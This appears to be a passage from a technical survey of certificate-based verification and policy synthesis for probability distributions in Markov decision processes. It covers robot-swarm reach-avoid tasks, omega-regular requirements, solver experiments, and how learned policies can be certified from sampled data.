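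In the last step, the algorithm passes the constraints to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a combination of equations and inequalities. Every solution gives a policy, a certificate and the multipliers needed to check it.

Three constraints in the 2024 paper do not match the definition. The constraint for condition 2 omits "until the target", so it would rule out tasks in which the swarm becomes unsafe after arriving. The constraint for condition 5 has the wrong sign before the 1, which would allow R to rise. In the existential version, the constraint for condition 1 requires I to contain all of Init. Akshay and colleagues print the solver query, except for its non-negativity constraints, for one test grid, and this query handles the target and the sign correctly.

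### What the search can miss

The algorithm is relatively complete, meaning that if a memoryless policy and an affine certificate exist, it finds a solution for some template size. Nobody knows this size in advance, so if the solver shows that no certificate with one inequality exists, a certificate with two may still exist.

Sometimes no template size is large enough. Suppose robots move between two states, A and B, each robot switches with probability 0.9 at every step, and all start in A. The share of robots in A is 1, then 0.1, then 0.82. The target is a share in A between 0.8 and 0.85, which the swarm reaches at step 2.

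An affine invariant that contains the first two distributions also contains every mixture of them, including the one with half the robots in each state. That mixture is outside the target and stays the same after one step, so R cannot decrease there. The three distributions in the stream form a certificate, but affine inequalities cannot describe a set with a gap in the middle.

Akshay and colleagues (2023) suggest two extensions, neither of which they tested. Polynomial inequalities could describe more complicated invariants, with Putinar's Positivstellensatz used to eliminate the universal quantifiers. The algorithm could also explicitly compute the distributions reachable in the first few steps and search for an invariant only from there.

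### Policies that depend on the distribution

To find distributionally memoryless policies, Akshay and colleagues use a template in which each action probability is a quotient of two affine expressions in the current masses, as in the rule 0.25/μ(A). Extra constraints ensure that the denominators are positive and that the action probabilities in each state sum to 1.

The 2023 program found this rule together with the invariant μ(B) = ¼, μ(A) ≥ ¼. The condition μ(A) ≥ ¼ ensures that the quotient never exceeds 1. The policy moves a quarter of the total mass from A to B, and A then holds ½μ(A) + ⅛, which is again at least ¼.

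Multiplying out the denominators turns some of the affine inequalities into polynomial ones, so Farkas' lemma no longer applies. The algorithm instead uses Handelman's theorem, which also allows products of the given inequalities. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x² ≥ 0 because it is the product of x and 1 − x. The user sets a limit on the number of factors in each product.

The results are still sound, because sums and products of non-negative quantities are non-negative. But the algorithm loses relative completeness for three reasons:

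- The template covers only quotients of affine expressions, while a task may need another kind of rule.
- A proof may need products with more factors than the limit allows.
- Handelman's theorem guarantees a proof only for strict inequalities. For example, (x − ½)² ≥ 0 is true for all x between 0 and 1, but no sum of products of x and 1 − x proves it. Every such product is positive at x = ½, where the square is 0.

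The 2024 version also requires every inequality proved in this way to hold strictly. Taken literally, this excludes the invariant μ(B) = ¼, since the two inequalities that make up an equation cannot both be strict.

### The complexity of the search

Once the algorithm has removed the "for all" quantifiers, it must decide whether any real numbers satisfy a list of polynomial equations and inequalities. This problem is called the existential theory of the reals, and it is known to be in PSPACE, meaning that an algorithm can solve it with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the constraints. The number of constraints is polynomial in the size of the MDP and the templates, so Akshay and colleagues conclude that the search for a certificate is also in PSPACE.

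A result from autumn 2026 improves this bound. In June, *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (2026) still listed as open the question of whether the existential theory of the reals belongs to the counting hierarchy, a family of complexity classes inside PSPACE. Problems at the hierarchy's first level involve deciding whether more than half of a machine's possible random choices lead to "yes", and machines at each higher level can use answers to problems from the level below.

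*∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) proves that the existential theory of the reals is in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy. ChatGPT wrote almost all of the proof. A week later, OpenAI released a similar proof that places the problem at level 26. Meiburg's result implies that, for a given template size, deciding whether a memoryless policy with an affine certificate exists is also in the fourth level.

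The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists the OpenAI result as "Existential–universal real sentences in the counting hierarchy". The search for a certificate has this form before Farkas' lemma simplifies it, because it looks for a policy and a certificate that satisfy the conditions for all distributions. Meiburg proves that sentences with any fixed number of such alternations are in the hierarchy, and the general bound gives level 35 for two. The result also covers quotient policies, so a complete algorithm for the quotient-policy template exists in principle. The incompleteness comes from limiting the products used in Handelman's theorem.

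None of this makes the solvers faster. The first level of the hierarchy already includes all of NP, and the proofs do not provide a practical algorithm.

### Experiments

In 2023, Akshay and colleagues tested their method for proving safety on five models with three to ten states. Two of the models involve decisions, and three are Markov chains. For each model, the program took 2 to 10 seconds to find an invariant with two or three inequalities. For the model with states A, B and C, the researchers gave the solver the correct values of 8 of the 92 unknowns, because the running time otherwise varied too much.

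One of the Markov chains has ten states in a row. Each state passes all of its mass to the next, except the last, which keeps half and sends half back to the ninth. Every state starts with a tenth of the mass, and the last must never hold less than that. The program added the inequality that the last two states together always hold at least a fifth. After each step, the last state holds at least half of the mass the two held before it, which is at least a tenth.

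The 2024 experiments mostly use swarms on grids, with the same thresholds of 90% for the goal cells and 10% for certain narrow cells. In some cells, a robot's move can fail or slip sideways. A memoryless policy can keep a narrow passage clear by making most robots wait. In one computed policy, robots in a certain cell wait with probability 63/64 and otherwise move on.

The table shows how long the program took to build the constraints and how long the solver needed. The solver had a ten-minute limit. An invariant with one inequality was enough for every example.

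| Model | States | Verification: build | Verification: solve | Synthesis: build | Synthesis: solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-by-4 grid | 7 | 1 s | under 1 s | 2 s | under 1 s |
| 3-by-5 grid, two goals | 11 | 3 s | under 1 s | 7 s | under 1 s |
| 5-by-4 grid | 15 | 2 s | under 1 s | 6 s | 1 s |
| 8-by-8 grid | 32 | 8 s | 1 s | 19 s | timed out |
| 20-by-10 grid | 88 | 68 s | 2 s | 238 s | timed out |
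| Insulin in the body | 5 | 2 s | 3 s | no decisions | no decisions |
| PageRank | 5 | 2 s | under 1 s | no decisions | no decisions |

The method verified a given policy in all seven models and found a policy in three of the five grids. It also did both on two other grids, with 7 and 12 states.

Query size does not explain the timeouts. Verification on the 20-by-10 grid has 642 unknowns and took the solver 2 seconds, while synthesis on the 8-by-8 grid has only 312 and did not finish. Akshay and colleagues attribute the difference to the simpler structure of the verification queries. Most of the time needed to build the constraints is spent in a general-purpose algebra package, and they expect specialised code to reduce it.

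Solver times are also unpredictable. In 2024, the same problem sometimes took 10 or 100 times longer to solve, probably because of an unlucky random start. In 2023, restarting the program could change the time from seconds to hours. Adding a logically redundant assumption to a constraint sometimes made the solver much faster. A single timeout is therefore weak evidence that a problem is too hard for the method.

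The solution for the 5-by-4 grid shows that a valid certificate can give a useless bound on arrival time. The ranking function starts at about 3 × 10¹⁶, so the certificate guarantees arrival only within that many steps. Following the printed policy through the grid gives an arrival time of about 100 steps.

Even 100 steps is slow for such a small grid. Under this policy, robots shuttle between two neighbouring cells, and almost all of them escape only because 5% of the moves in one direction slip into a third cell, two steps from the goal. None of the constraints favours a fast policy. A user could cap the initial value of R with one more linear inequality, but might then need a larger template.

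Akshay and colleagues do not compare their program with any other method, because they know of no earlier automated tool for distributional reach-avoidance. But simulation would be a natural baseline for verification on the grids. The policy and the starting distribution are given, so a program only has to keep multiplying a vector of at most 88 numbers by a matrix until the swarm arrives. The synthesis results are better evidence for the method, since simulation does not find a policy.

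None of these times depends on the size of the swarm, because the distributional model of the 20-by-10 grid has 88 states for any number of robots. A model of the joint positions of 100 robots on the same grid would have 88¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10¹⁹⁴.

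## From reach-avoidance to all omega-regular requirements on distributions

A reach-avoid certificate cannot prove that a swarm keeps returning to its target, or that one room fills up whenever another does. In July 2025, Akshay and colleagues introduced certificates for all omega-regular requirements on the sequence of distributions, including all those that LTL can express.

### Temporal logic on a single stream

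The distributional version of LTL replaces ordinary LTL's atoms, which are labels of the current state, with inequalities about the current distribution, such as "at least 90% of the mass is on the goal" or "A holds more mass than B". At each step, the true atoms together form one letter, so the sequence of distributions forms an infinite word. The system meets the requirement if a Büchi automaton for the formula accepts this word.

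Under "always fast" in the three-state example, the atom "goal ≥ 0.9" is false at steps 0 to 3 and true from step 4 on. The stream therefore satisfies ◇□(goal ≥ 0.9).

A formula about runs can hold with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, but a formula about the stream of distributions is either true or false. *Model Checking Markov Chains as Distribution Transformers* (Aghamov, Baier et al., 2024) gives the example of a weather model and the question of whether every week will have a day with less than a 25% chance of rain. This cannot be checked on a single run, because a run shows only whether each day is rainy or dry.

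The single stream also allows a simpler automaton. Its future is already determined, so guesses need no restriction and any Büchi automaton works. LCRL needs a limit-deterministic automaton because its agent has to guess without knowing the future.

Researchers applied LTL to distributions before these certificates existed. As *On LTL Model Checking for Low-Dimensional Discrete Linear Dynamical Systems* (2020) recounts, Agrawal and colleagues divided the space of distributions into boxes and used the boxes as atoms. They found that the resulting words can be too irregular for a finite automaton to describe, and turned to approximate checking. This irregularity occurs in the four-room example, where the share of robots in room A swings above and below 25% in a pattern that never repeats.

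For Markov chains, Aghamov and colleagues show that an algorithm can exactly decide every omega-regular requirement, even with polynomial inequalities as atoms, if the transition matrix has at most three nonzero eigenvalues with absolute value below 1. This covers the four rooms and every other chain with up to four states. Without such a limit, the problem is at least as hard as the order-5 case of the Skolem problem, which is still open.

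### The certificate

The product now consists of pairs (q, μ), where q is an automaton state and μ is a distribution. At each step, the automaton reads the letter of μ and moves to a new state, while the policy turns μ into the next distribution.

A certificate is again a pair. The invariant I is a set of pairs (q, μ), and the ranking function C gives each pair a real number. They have to meet three conditions:

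1. **Start.** For every permitted starting distribution μ₀, the pair (q₀, μ₀) is in I and C is at least 0 there.
2. **Accepting states.** From every pair in I with an accepting q and C ≥ 0, some move of the automaton leads to a pair in I with C ≥ 0.
3. **Other states.** The same holds when q is not accepting, and C also falls by at least 1.

These conditions are sound because C cannot keep falling by 1 without becoming negative, so the automaton must reach an accepting state after finitely many steps. There C may rise to any value, and then it starts falling again. In a reach-avoid certificate, this descent happens only once.

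(The formal definition requires a suitable move for every letter, even for letters that cannot occur inside I. The automaton therefore needs a "failed" state to move to, instead of simply having no transition.)

### A swarm that keeps returning

Suppose that in the three-state example, robots on the goal can stay or return to the start. Robots at the start always use "fast". Robots on the goal stay until at least 90% of the swarm is there, then all return. If all robots begin at the start, at least 90% are on the goal at steps 4, 8, 12 and so on.

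Let s, g and h again be the masses on the start, the goal and the hazard. The requirement is

□◇(g ≥ 0.9) ∧ □(h ≤ 0.1),

or "again and again at least 90% on the goal, and never more than 10% on the hazard". Its automaton has three states. It begins in "waiting" and moves to the accepting state "seen" when it reads g ≥ 0.9. From "seen" it goes back to "waiting" at the next step. If it ever reads h > 0.1, it moves to "failed" and stays there.

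For the certificate, let I contain all pairs with h ≤ 0.05 whose automaton state is not "failed". Let C be 21 − 20g in "waiting" and 0 in "seen". The conditions hold for these reasons:

- At the beginning, h is 0 and C is 21.
- As in the reach-avoid certificate for "always fast", the hazard holds at most 5% after every step. The automaton therefore never moves to "failed", and the stream never leaves I.
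- In "waiting" with g below 0.9, all robots on the goal stay, so C falls by more than 1, just as R did in that certificate.
- In "waiting" with g at 0.9 or above, C is at least 1. The automaton moves to "seen", where C is 0.
- From "seen", the automaton returns to "waiting", where C is at least 1. It may rise here because "seen" is accepting.

C is never above 21 in "waiting", so the certificate guarantees at most 22 steps between visits to "seen", though the actual number is 4.

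A swarm that stays on the goal forever would also meet this requirement. Adding □◇(s ≥ 0.9), "at least 90% of the robots are at the start infinitely often", rules out that behavior and every memoryless policy. Both "fast" and "slow" leave some robots at the start, so under a memoryless policy the distribution converges and cannot keep alternating between the two places. The policy with returns succeeds because at least 90% of the robots are at the start one step after each return.

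### Completeness and the need for memory

Akshay and colleagues prove that a certificate exists whenever a distributionally memoryless policy meets the requirement. The invariant consists of the pairs along an accepting run of the automaton, and C is the number of steps to the next accepting state.

The printed proof has a gap. When several moves of the automaton can still lead to acceptance, the proof uses the one whose target comes first in a fixed list. For a formula such as ◇□p, the automaton can then fail to ever reach an accepting state, because it can always wait another step before guessing that p will hold from now on. Choosing a move that leads to an accepting state as soon as possible closes the gap, so the theorem is correct.

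For reach-avoidance, distributionally memoryless policies are as good as any others. Akshay and colleagues note that this may fail for omega-regular requirements, and a small example shows that it does. Suppose all robots start in X, from which each can go to Y or Z, and both lead back to X on the next step. The requirement is to have at least 90% of the robots in Y infinitely often and at least 90% in Z infinitely often. All robots are back in X every second step, and a distributionally memoryless policy sends the same fraction to Y each time, so it fails. A policy that alternates between sending all robots to Y and sending them all to Z meets the requirement.

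One solution is to let the policy also depend on the automaton state. If any policy meets the requirement, one of this kind does. From each pair (q, μ) that can still lead to acceptance, this policy follows a shortest route to an accepting pair that can also still lead to acceptance.

### Searching for certificates

The search uses the same templates as for reach-avoidance, but with a separate ranking function and list of inequalities for each automaton state. As before, it is relatively complete for memoryless policies, but not for policies that depend on the distribution through quotients of affine expressions. Neither template can express the policy with returns, because its action probabilities jump at 90%.

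The search is again in PSPACE, but measured in the size of the automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the LTL formula.

The program's certificate for the MDP with states A, B and C shows how such a proof works. All of A's mass moves to B at every step, and B must hold at least 0.249 of the total again and again. While the automaton waits, the ranking function is

C = 1 + 250μ(A) + 750μ(C).

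One step lowers it by 250 − 1000μ(B), which is at least 1 exactly when μ(B) is at most 0.249. The invariant contains every distribution, so the certificate proves the requirement for every starting distribution, although the program had to prove it for only one.

If the threshold were exactly 0.25, the requirement would still hold, because B's mass approaches 0.25 while moving above and below it. But no affine ranking function would work with this automaton, since consecutive distributions near the limit are almost equal and an affine function cannot fall by 1 between them.

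### Experiments

Akshay and colleagues solved 20 tasks on a laptop processor with 8 GB of memory. The table shows nine of them. In the grid tasks, the program had to find a policy that brings at least 90% of the robots to a slippery target cell infinitely often. In two of these tasks, at most 50% of the robots could be in a narrow passage at any step.

| Model | Requirement | Task | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
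| 3-by-3 grid | □◇(target ≥ 0.9) | synthesis | 6 s |
| 3-by-3 grid | the same, and □(passage ≤ 0.5) | synthesis | under 5 s |
| 4-by-4 grid | □◇(target ≥ 0.9) | synthesis | 10 s |
| 4-by-4 grid | the same, and □(passage ≤ 0.5) | synthesis | 13 s |
| 5-by-5 grid | □◇(target ≥ 0.9) | synthesis | 303 s |
| PageRank | ◇□(page 2 > 0.2) | verification | 64 s |
| PageRank | □(page 3 ≥ 0.2 → ◇(page 2 ≥ 0.2)) | verification | 45 s |
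| States A, B, C | □◇(B ≥ 0.249) | verification | under 2 s |
| States A, B, C | □◇(B ≥ 0.249) | synthesis | under 2 s |

One inequality per automaton state was enough for every task. With two, the program solved only 8 of 12 tasks within five minutes. All the policies it found are memoryless. The running time rose from 10 seconds on the 4-by-4 grid to 303 seconds on the 5-by-5 grid, which suggests that the program cannot yet handle much larger grids.

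Some of the tasks test very little. One PageRank requirement is "whenever page 2 holds at least 0.2, it eventually holds at least 0.2", which is true of any system. Two other tasks, on the model with A, B and C, require B to hold at least 0.249 until C holds at least 0.25. If each state starts with a third of the mass, as in the paper's running example, C already holds more than 0.25 at step 0, so the requirement is met immediately.

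For a known policy and starting distribution, simulation is often an alternative to a certificate, even though these requirements cover infinitely many steps. If no threshold equals a value that the probability masses approach, the sequence of true atoms eventually repeats in a cycle. A program can then run the automaton on that sequence once a convergence bound shows where the repetition begins.

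### Invariants for sampling algorithms

A program that uses random numbers also turns one distribution over states into the next, where a state is the values of the program's variables. *Verifying Sampling Algorithms via Distributional Invariants* (Zilken, Batz and colleagues, September 2025) uses this view to prove that programs produce random numbers with exactly the right probabilities.

Their first example is von Neumann's method for getting a fair result from a biased coin. The program tosses the coin twice, outputs the first result if the two differ, and otherwise starts again. The invariant is that the outputs 0 and 1 always have equal probability. If the coin shows heads 40% of the time, each output has probability 0.24 after one round and ½(1 − 0.52ⁿ) after n rounds.

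These probabilities never reach ½, so the final distribution is not in the stream. The proof rule therefore extends the invariant, restricted to finished runs, to the limits of increasing sequences of distributions, so the two outputs also have equal probability in the limit. A separate proof shows that the program stops with probability 1, so both limiting probabilities must be ½.

The Fast Dice Roller produces a uniform number between 0 and n − 1 from fair coin tosses. It starts with v = 1 and c = 0 and repeats the following steps while v is less than n:

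1. Double v.
2. Toss a coin and replace c with 2c or 2c + 1.
3. If c is at least n, subtract n from both v and c.

At the end, the program outputs c. For n = 3, two tosses give v = 4, and c is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. The program outputs c if it is 0, 1 or 2, and returns to v = 1 and c = 0 if it is 3. The main part of the invariant is that, for each value of v, c is equally likely to be any integer from 0 to min(v, n) − 1. The invariant proves the program correct for every n, whereas a probabilistic model checker has to build a separate Markov chain for each n and can check only finitely many.

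The Fast Loaded Dice Roller outputs i with probability proportional to a given weight aᵢ. With weights 3, 2 and 1, each attempt outputs the three values with probabilities 3/8, 2/8 and 1/8, and the program starts again with the remaining probability 2/8. Here the invariant implies only that each output has at most its intended probability. These upper bounds add up to 1, so if the program stops with probability 1, each output must have exactly its intended probability.

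Zilken and colleagues prove that invariants of a program loop correspond exactly to distributional invariants of a Markov chain with one state for each assignment of values to the variables. This chain can have infinitely many states, which the templates for finite MDPs cannot handle. Zilken and colleagues found and proved the invariants by hand and leave automation to future work. Their programs also involve no choice of policy.

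### Extensions in 2026

Some requirements are not linear in the distribution. *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Akshay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find policies that keep the probability mass concentrated on few states. The entropy −Σ μ(s) ln μ(s) measures this concentration. It is 0 when one state holds all the mass and largest when all states hold equal mass. Even approximating the lowest achievable entropy to within a certain fixed error is intractable under standard assumptions.

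They still search for affine invariants and use convex duality to bound the entropy inside them. Given a policy and an invariant, a checker can verify the bound in polynomial time, up to a small error. But the bounds can be loose. On one five-state model, the program proved a bound of 0.693, while the optimum is 0.304. One reason is that an affine invariant contains every mixture of its distributions. If all the mass alternates between two states, the entropy is 0 at every step, but the invariant also contains the even mixture, which has entropy ln 2, or about 0.693.

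*Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (Carelli and Finkbeiner, 2026) defines a logic that can condition probabilities on part of a run. To express a distributional requirement, the paper uses a Markov chain to generate a random schedule of actions that ignores the states. The mass on a state is then the probability of being in that state given the schedule so far. The formula is true when a random schedule works with positive probability, rather than when at least one schedule works. For reaching a target, the two conditions are essentially equivalent. For "never more than 10% on the hazard", they can differ, because a single safe infinite schedule may have probability zero. Checking the full logic is undecidable, but it becomes decidable if all probabilities except the outermost are compared only with 0 or 1.

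Real swarms are finite, so their proportions fluctuate around the stream. In *Policy Synthesis for Finite Populations of MDP Agents*, Fu and Dubey (2026) account for these fluctuations in reach-avoid requirements over a fixed number of steps. They track the mean and variance σ² of the proportion in a region and use Cantelli's inequality, by which the proportion exceeds its mean by d or more with probability at most σ²/(σ² + d²). For 100 robots under "always fast", this gives an upper bound of 16% on the probability that more than 10% are on the hazard at step 1, while the true probability is about 1%. If the policy reacts to the observed proportions, the robots no longer move independently, so the formulas for the mean and variance become approximations and a rigorous certificate also needs bounds on their errors.

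Fluctuations matter more for requirements that never end. When 100 robots follow the policy with returns, each trip from the start has roughly a 1% chance of putting more than ten of them on the hazard at once. The stream of distributions satisfies □(h ≤ 0.1), but the 100 robots will eventually violate it with probability 1.

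## Comparing and combining the two approaches

In the three-state example, LCRL chooses "always slow", which meets the swarm requirement at step 11. "Always fast" also meets it, and does so sooner, at step 4. Whether "always fast" is good enough depends on how many robots there are and what the hazard does to them.

### One robot, ten robots or a thousand

*Chance and Mass Interpretations of Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2025) distinguishes two ways to interpret a probability. If the probability of entering the hazard is 0.05, the chance interpretation is that a robot may or may not enter it, as in a coin toss, and the mass interpretation is that exactly 5% of a population enters it. An MDP has two sources of probability, the policy's random choices and the environment's transitions, and each can have either interpretation. The usual view of MDPs, which LCRL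 shares, treats both as chance, while distributional certificates treat both as mass.

The mixed cases matter in practice. Suppose the policy starts by choosing between fast and slow with a fair coin toss, and at most 3% of a large swarm may be on the hazard. If every robot tosses its own coin, 2.5% of the swarm enters the hazard at the first step, which is within the limit. If a central controller tosses one coin for the whole swarm, 5% enters with probability ½, which exceeds the limit.

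The table shows how likely "always fast" is to meet the swarm requirement when we apply that requirement to the actual proportions in a finite group of independent robots.

| Number of robots | 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.99 | almost 1 |

With one robot, the requirement is the same as ¬hazard U goal and is met with probability 10/11. With fewer than ten robots, a single robot on the hazard exceeds the 10% limit, so all N robots must succeed, which has probability (10/11)ᴺ. Ten robots may have one on the hazard at a time. Their main risk is that two or more enter the hazard at the first step, which has probability 8.6%. For a thousand robots, the chance of exceeding the limit at that step is below one in a billion. "Always slow" succeeds with probability 1 for any number of robots.

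The distributional requirement therefore describes a thousand robots well but five robots poorly. A certificate for "always fast" would be correct, but a group of five would still fail in 38% of cases.

The kind of harm also matters. Under "always fast", about 9% of the robots pass through the hazard at some point, although no more than 5% are there at once. If every visit damages a robot, even the owner of a large swarm should use the run-level requirement too.

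### The two methods side by side

| | LCRL | Distributional certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | LTL on single runs | Reach-avoidance, or any omega-regular property, on the sequence of distributions |
| Knowledge of the model | None; the learner samples the environment | All transition probabilities |
| Policy | Memoryless on the product MDP, so finite memory on the environment | Memoryless, or dependent on the current distribution through quotients |
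| What the user receives | A policy and an estimate of its success probability | A policy, an invariant and a ranking function |
| Who can check it | Only someone who has a model or runs new tests | Anyone who has the transition table |
| Cost | Up to 180,000 episodes and two and a half days in the largest finite task | Seconds to about five minutes in the solved cases |
| Largest cases | 4,251,000 states, and continuous spaces | 88 states for checking a given policy; 15 states for finding one for reach-avoidance, and a 5-by-5 grid for "infinitely often" |

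The state counts in the last row refer to different kinds of results. LCRL's result for its largest finite case is a policy whose success probability was only estimated. The result for the 88-state case is a proof, but it concerns a policy that the program received as input.

The two columns complement each other to some extent. LCRL can supply a policy to certify, and further samples can supply an approximate model.

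### Learning first and certifying afterwards

This suggests a procedure with five steps:

1. **Learn.** Run LCRL on the product MDP and stop at any time, whether or not the values have converged.
2. **Fix the policy.** On the product it is memoryless, so the product becomes a finite Markov chain. If the automaton has several accepting sets, the product states must include the frontier.
3. **Estimate.** Take new samples of every environment state and action that the policy uses. The user already knows how the automaton moves, so product states that share an environment state and an action can share one estimate.
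4. **Certify.** Look for a certificate that is valid for every chain close enough to the estimated one.
5. **Repeat if necessary.** If no certificate turns up, train further and try again with new samples. Each attempt has to use up part of the permitted failure probability, for example 2.5% for the first and 1.25% for the second.

A requirement on environment states carries over to the product. The mass on the goal is the sum of the masses on all product states that contain the goal, so an affine limit on it stays affine. The product also allows claims about whole runs, through the mass on states with "done".

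The procedure can test a distributional requirement, but LCRL does not train a policy to meet one. The LCRL reward depends on one agent's run, not on where the rest of the swarm is. An agent earns no extra reward for waiting until a narrow passage is clear, so its policy could easily fail the fourth step, and more training would not help.

### How far off the estimates may be

The error bounds in this subsection and the next are new calculations based on standard inequalities, not results from a published paper.

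Suppose training stopped early and left the agent with "always fast". Let P be the true transition matrix and P̂ the estimate, and suppose the absolute differences between the entries in each row of P̂ and the same row of P add up to at most ε. For example, the differences between the rows (0.45, 0.5, 0.05) and (0.46, 0.49, 0.05) add up to 0.02.

Both chains begin with the same distribution. At each step, multiplying both distributions by the same transition matrix never increases the total difference between them, and using P̂ instead of P adds at most ε. After n steps, the total difference is therefore at most nε.

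Both distributions sum to 1, so the excess on some states equals the shortfall on the others. The mass on any state, or on any set of states, is then off by at most half the total:

|μ̂ₙ(A) − μₙ(A)| ≤ nε/2.

After four steps, the estimated mass on the goal is off by at most 2ε. If the estimated chain has a goal mass of 0.954 at step 4, the margin above 90% is 0.054, which allows ε = 0.027. The limit on the hazard is still met, because the hazard's estimated mass is at most 0.05 and the error over the first three steps is at most 0.041.

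The last step is to find how many samples make ε this small. For a row with k possible next states, a standard concentration bound says that after N samples the total difference is ε or more with probability at most

(2ᵏ − 2) e^(−Nε²/2).

Here k is 3. If the other two rows are known, 95% confidence requires N to be at least 2 ln(120)/ε², or about 13,100 samples of "fast" at the start. If those two rows also have to be estimated, each row needs about 16,100 samples.

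Waiting one more step, until step 5, reduces the number of samples needed to about 9,500, because the estimated goal mass is then 0.979 and the margin grows faster than the error bound. After step 5, the margin can hardly grow, but the error bound still increases with every step.

A user can test this particular claim with far fewer samples by running the policy and counting the outcomes. About 880 runs of four steps each would confirm with 95% confidence that the goal mass at step 4 is at least 90% and that the hazard stays within its limit before then, again provided that the counts come out close to the true values. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states. With 13,100 samples for each of Pacman's 4,251,000 states, estimating the model would take almost 56 billion steps, compared with at most 720 million for training.

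A model is therefore worth estimating only if the user needs more than a test of one policy from one starting distribution with a fixed deadline. The estimated model can cover many starting distributions, or several policies with the same data.

### Certificates with slack

The bound nε/2 is loose because it assumes that errors accumulate at every step. A certificate can avoid this assumption if its conditions hold with enough margin that they remain true for every row within ε of the estimate.

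For "always fast", take ε = 0.1. No single entry of the row can be off by more than 0.05, so "fast" leads to the goal with probability at least 0.45 and to the hazard with probability at most 0.1. Let s, g and h be the masses on the start, the goal and the hazard. The invariant h ≤ 0.1 and the ranking function R = 23(1 − g) form a valid certificate for all of these rows:

- After one step, the hazard holds at most 0.1s, which is at most 0.1.
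- One step lowers R by at least 23(0.45s + h). Before the target, s + h is above 0.1, so the fall is more than 1.

This needs only about 960 samples of the start row. It guarantees arrival within 23 steps from every starting distribution with at most 10% on the hazard. It remains valid if the true probabilities change between steps, as long as they stay within the range.

About 240 samples are enough for "always slow". They give ε = 0.2, so "slow" leads to the goal with probability at least 0.1 and to the hazard with probability at most 0.1. With R = 100(1 − g), the swarm arrives within 100 steps.

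LCRL's preference for "always slow" also helps with run-level claims. Suppose the user wants to show that at least 90% of runs reach the goal without entering the hazard. This share equals the probability of going from the start to the goal, divided by the probability of leaving the start. Under "always slow", the claim still holds with an error of ε = 0.04, since the worst case is 0.18/0.2 = 0.9, and the sample size is about 6,000. Under "always fast", the true share is only just above 90%, so the claim holds with an error of ε = 0.01, and the sample size is about 96,000. A policy that maximises the success probability leaves the largest margin for errors in the model, even if the user would have accepted a lower probability.

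The same idea would extend the template search to models in which each probability has a range. For a given distribution, the worst row of transition probabilities for each state is at a corner of its permitted range, so the search could impose each condition only at the corners. The number of combinations of corners grows exponentially with the number of states, but a better encoding might avoid listing them.

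### Which claims need more than data

The claim "at least 90% on the goal by step 4" depends only on the first four steps, so it is finitary, and the impossibility theorem of Yang and colleagues does not apply to it. A transition too rare to appear in the data can move only a little probability mass within four steps. If its probability is 10⁻⁶, it moves at most 0.000004.

The procedure also has an easier task than the PAC algorithms the theorem covers, which must find a nearly optimal policy in every environment. It only tests whether one policy is good enough in one environment, and it can end without a certificate if the data are insufficient.

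"Never enter the pit" is different, because a transition into the pit with probability 10⁻⁶ has a 0.987 chance of never appearing in 13,100 samples. The error bound, nε/2, correctly gives no reassurance, since with ε = 0.027 it exceeds 1 from step 75 on. With more samples the bound would take longer to exceed 1, but it eventually would.

As in PAC learning, a known lower bound on the nonzero probabilities would help. With a bound of 0.05, 59 uses of "slow" without entering the hazard are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that "slow" never leads there.

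Guarantees over unlimited time are sometimes easier to establish for state distributions. The mass on the hazard after any step is a weighted average of the states' probabilities of moving to it. If each of these probabilities is at most 10%, the mass on the hazard after any step is also at most 10%. Finitely many samples can establish this bound, and an undetected 10⁻⁶ probability of entering the hazard makes no difference because mass keeps leaving it. If mass could never leave the hazard, the same probability at each step would push the mass there above 10% after about 105,000 steps.

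### Learning a run-level certificate from samples

The closest published work to this procedure concerns runs. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) ask whether samples from an unknown finite MDP can yield a proof that a fixed policy reaches a target with probability 1. The certificate is a ranking supermartingale, a non-negative function V of the state whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount at every step outside the target.

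Their first result is that no algorithm can learn such a certificate, or check a given one, with a number of samples that depends only on the size of the MDP and the desired confidence. The reason is again that a transition necessary for progress can be too rare to appear in the samples.

The proof for learning has a gap because it assumes that an algorithm cannot output a correct certificate before it has seen the rare transition. In the example, q₀ leads to q₁, which rarely leads to the target q₂. The values 2, 1 and 0 form a valid certificate however rare the last transition is, so an algorithm could guess them without any data. Two environments with opposite requirements close the gap. In one, state a rarely leads to b, and b rarely leads to the target. In the other, the roles of a and b are swapped. The first requires V(a) > V(b) and the second requires V(b) > V(a), so no single guess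 is correct in both.

The positive result is a transfer theorem. Suppose V is valid for an estimated model, where it falls by at least ε′ per step. Let B be the largest value of V, and let η be the total error of the estimated probabilities. If Bη < ε′, V is also valid for the true model. The natural choice for V is the expected number of steps to the target in the estimated model, which falls by exactly 1 per step.

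For "always fast" in the three-state example, the expected number of steps to the goal by any route is 1.91 from the start and 1 from the hazard. The theorem therefore allows a total error of up to 0.52. If only the start row is unknown, meeting this bound takes about 35 samples. So few samples can support a claim without a deadline because the robot has nowhere to get stuck in this example. Even an unseen transition could only lead to a state from which the robot still reaches the goal.

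For LTL tasks, the main limitation of Akshay and colleagues' method is that it requires the policy to reach the target with probability 1 from every state, including states that the policy never visits. In the product MDP for ¬hazard U goal, a run that enters "failed" never leaves it, so no valid V exists. Removing the failed states would require proof that "always slow" never reaches them, and samples alone cannot provide that proof.

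To fix the number of samples in advance, Akshay and colleagues assume a known lower bound p on all nonzero probabilities. Their theorem requires a total error of at most (p/2)ᴰ/(2D), where D is the largest number of steps on a shortest path to the target. For p = 0.1 and D = 5, the limit is about 3 in 100 million, which is too small to achieve in practice. They leave open whether the exponential dependence on D is necessary.

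A user can avoid relying on this worst case by computing B from the estimated model after sampling and multiplying it by the error bound for the number of samples taken. If the product is below 1, the certificate is valid with the chosen confidence, even without a lower bound on the probabilities. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because nobody can predict when the test will succeed.

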